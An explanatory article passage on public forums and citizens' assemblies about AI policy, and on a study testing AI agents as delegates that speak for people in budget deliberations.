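Governments don't have to act on what a forum decides. The Belgian panel met after negotiators had agreed on the EU's AI Act, and the organisers had asked it for a vision of the future instead of recommendations. Its members asked for a follow-up, perhaps because they feared there might not be one. BIT defends the forums it has run for Meta as feasible and says they produce concrete recommendations, but this doesn't show that Meta will act on them. Meta has promised to report from time to time on how the forums affect its decisions, and its official Kris Rose told Democracy Technologies that "the commitment is very real". A company can change a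 product faster than a parliament can change a law, but it can also reverse the change later.

In 2026, some politicians and academics were still calling for national citizens' assemblies. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended one in June, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and had already done so in its first report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day meeting of 99 people that spring, which led to a similar call to the Scottish and British governments.

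### Sending an AI delegate

Software might be able to represent the millions of people who can't fit in a forum. Anthis and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested three methods for this with 746 people, who helped divide a budget for AI safety. In the first, each person joined a discussion with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In the second, an AI agent interviewed the person and then spoke for them in a discussion among agents. In the third, a single AI system interviewed the person and wrote the policy by itself.

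Most people preferred to speak for themselves, but they liked having a delegate better than leaving everything to one AI system. The delegate closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and speaking in person. For example, if the single system had scored 50 and speaking in person 60, the delegate would have scored about 57.

In a separate experiment with simulated people, the researchers measured how close the final budget came to what each person had wanted:

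similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences between the two budgets)

Someone who wanted to split the money 40, 30, 20 and 10 but got an equal split would have differences of 15, 5, 5 and 15, and so a similarity of 80. Across 5,947 discussions, people got closer to what they wanted if they told their agent to write longer messages, be less cooperative or state their preferences in numbers. Agents based on Claude had the most influence and those based on Mistral the least. A system like this could favour people who know how to instruct an agent or can pay for a better one, much as ordinary meetings favour confident speakers.

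An agent that joins a forum for someone also does some of the thinking that the forum is meant to get that person to do. Participants in the human study changed their policy views more when they joined the discussion themselves than when an agent joined for them.
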